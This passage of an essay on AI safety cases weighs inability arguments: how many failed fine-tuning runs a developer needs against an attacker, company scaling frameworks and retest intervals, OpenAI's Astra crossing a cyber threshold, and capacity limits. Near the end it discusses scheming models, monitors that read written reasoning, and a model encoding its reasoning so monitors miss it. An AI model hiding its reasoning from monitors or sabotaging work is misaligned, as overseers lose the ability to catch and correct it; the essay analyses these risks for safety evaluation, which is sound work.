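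We can calculate how many failed runs the developer would need. Let $p$ be the recipe's success rate per run, $n$ the number of runs the developer makes, and $m$ the number the attacker can make. If all $n$ runs fail, the 95% upper bound on $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For the attacker's chance of success to be no more than 5% at that bound, we also need $(1-p)^m \geq 0.95$. Together these give

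$$\frac{n}{m} \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.$$

To support this kind of claim with failed runs alone, the developer would therefore need about 58 times as many runs as the attacker, or roughly 1,460 runs costing $5.8 million. Those runs would cover only one recipe.

The twelve-month window raises the standard further. If better methods and cheaper hardware together triple what a dollar buys each year, an attacker who starts at the end of the window will have the equivalent of 150,000 of today's GPU-hours. The developer could match that in a single long run for $300,000. That run would test for slow learning much better than another set of short runs, but it would cover only one recipe and one seed.

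Measuring partial progress would also help. If even the best fine-tuned version fails the easiest component tasks, and its success rate on them barely improves over the long run, an attacker is probably far from getting the model to complete the full tasks. If it passes most of the component tasks and is still improving, a score of zero on the full tasks should not be reassuring. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts prepare a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Those experts could try to end the plateau by any method within the attacker's budget, and a single success would refute the developer's claim.

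Even if the claim holds for twelve months, the published weights will still be available afterwards. After three years at the same rate of improvement, $100,000 would buy the equivalent of 1.35 million of today's GPU-hours. A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access could limit how much fine-tuning each customer does, test the model again after six months, and withdraw it if necessary. The safety case would then depend partly on those controls and on nobody stealing the weights.

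### What developers and regulators require

Companies have tried to allow for later gains by keeping a margin below their danger thresholds and by repeating their tests. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did both. To keep using its basic safeguards, the company had to judge that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not show this, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

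Anthropic used easier tasks as an early warning for autonomous AI research abilities. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, the company considered the more dangerous abilities ruled out.

Anthropic also committed to a new round of full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. It counted that progress in calendar time because it had no better way to measure it. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set similar intervals of a sixfold increase in effective compute and three months of progress in fine-tuning.

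These intervals are long compared with the warning that forecasts can give. On three of four tasks, Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method could predict the point where improvement starts only when it was less than a fourfold increase in compute away. A model could therefore perform at chance in one round of tests and be well past that point by the next, without a forecast from the first round predicting it.

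The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on judgement. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. For the risk that a misaligned AI system sabotages important work, the first such argument may depend heavily on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the system tends to behave.

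Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its industry-wide recommendations also cover attackers who steal and modify a model's weights, but the company does not promise to meet those recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

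Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to keep safety margins that allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing. They also agree to match, when testing, the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically manage and, with some exceptions, to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

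OpenAI's recent experience shows how quickly a new model can gain a capability its predecessor was found to lack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks several kinds of dangerous capability, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company can revise an assessment when new data emerge.

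OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

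The earlier assessments may well have been right about the earlier models, but they would have failed as a basis for predicting what those models' successor could do. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, so it also needed a different kind of case for releasing the model. This change requires more computing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and evaluation adds roughly 20% to the computing it takes to run them.

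Unlike diagnosing stalls, testing every new model can detect a new ability regardless of what had been holding the old model back. But a developer can test only the versions it knows about. Somebody with a copy of the weights could end a plateau with a few days of fine-tuning, long before the next scheduled report.

### The case for using capacity limits

Unlike any test, a proven capacity limit holds against training methods that nobody has invented yet, so the developer doesn't have to guess the attacker's skill, budget or patience.

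Storage is the clearest example. Suppose a hospital trains a model with 1 billion parameters on patient data that takes up 5 terabytes even after the best possible compression. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 2 gigabytes, so they can hold at most 0.04% of the data, however anyone trains or prompts the model. The model therefore can't leak the whole archive, but it might still leak the most sensitive patient's record, so the hospital would have to test for that.

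Limits on a single forward pass could also be useful. Balesni and colleagues point out that scheming would be much easier to detect if AI systems could reason only in human-readable language. If a harmful plan needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor might catch them. OpenAI uses monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and can trigger a security response. A limit on hidden computation would give more reason to rely on such monitoring, but would not stop the model from carrying out the plan.

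Using a stalled capability in a safety case still requires care, given the assumptions behind the known proofs. Training could move a measured limit, since implicit chain of thought taught a small model to carry out internally the steps it had first learned to write down. A model might also write its reasoning in a form that monitors don't understand.

### The case against

For most dangerous abilities, nobody has stated a limit precisely enough to prove it. Parity and storage have exact definitions, but "help a novice attack a power station" does not, and there may be many ways to do it. A proof would have to cover all of them, along with the tools, written steps and human help available to a real attacker.

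Measured limits are easier to obtain, but many have turned out to be limits of training rather than capacity. Examples include apparent limits on how many facts a model can store and how wide it must be to do modular addition. A safety case built on either measurement would have understated what the model could learn.

Research on capacity is also more likely to weaken an inability argument than to strengthen it. A developer who investigates a stall thoroughly will probably either get the model to learn the task, which refutes the argument, or keep failing, which leaves open whether the model could learn it.

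Finally, inability arguments become less useful as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence of safety for weak systems, but expect them to fail for much more capable ones. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Developing controls that would still work once a model has those abilities may do more good than explaining why today's model lacks them.

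The objections are stronger when the claim concerns a broad skill or a future model. Capacity evidence is worth using for a narrow claim about a fixed system, such as how much data its weights can hold. For broader claims, diagnosing a stall is more useful for deciding when to test again than for supporting the claim. If success on component tasks is rising, or a small change to the training recipe has just ended a similar plateau in another model, the developer should not wait six months to retest.
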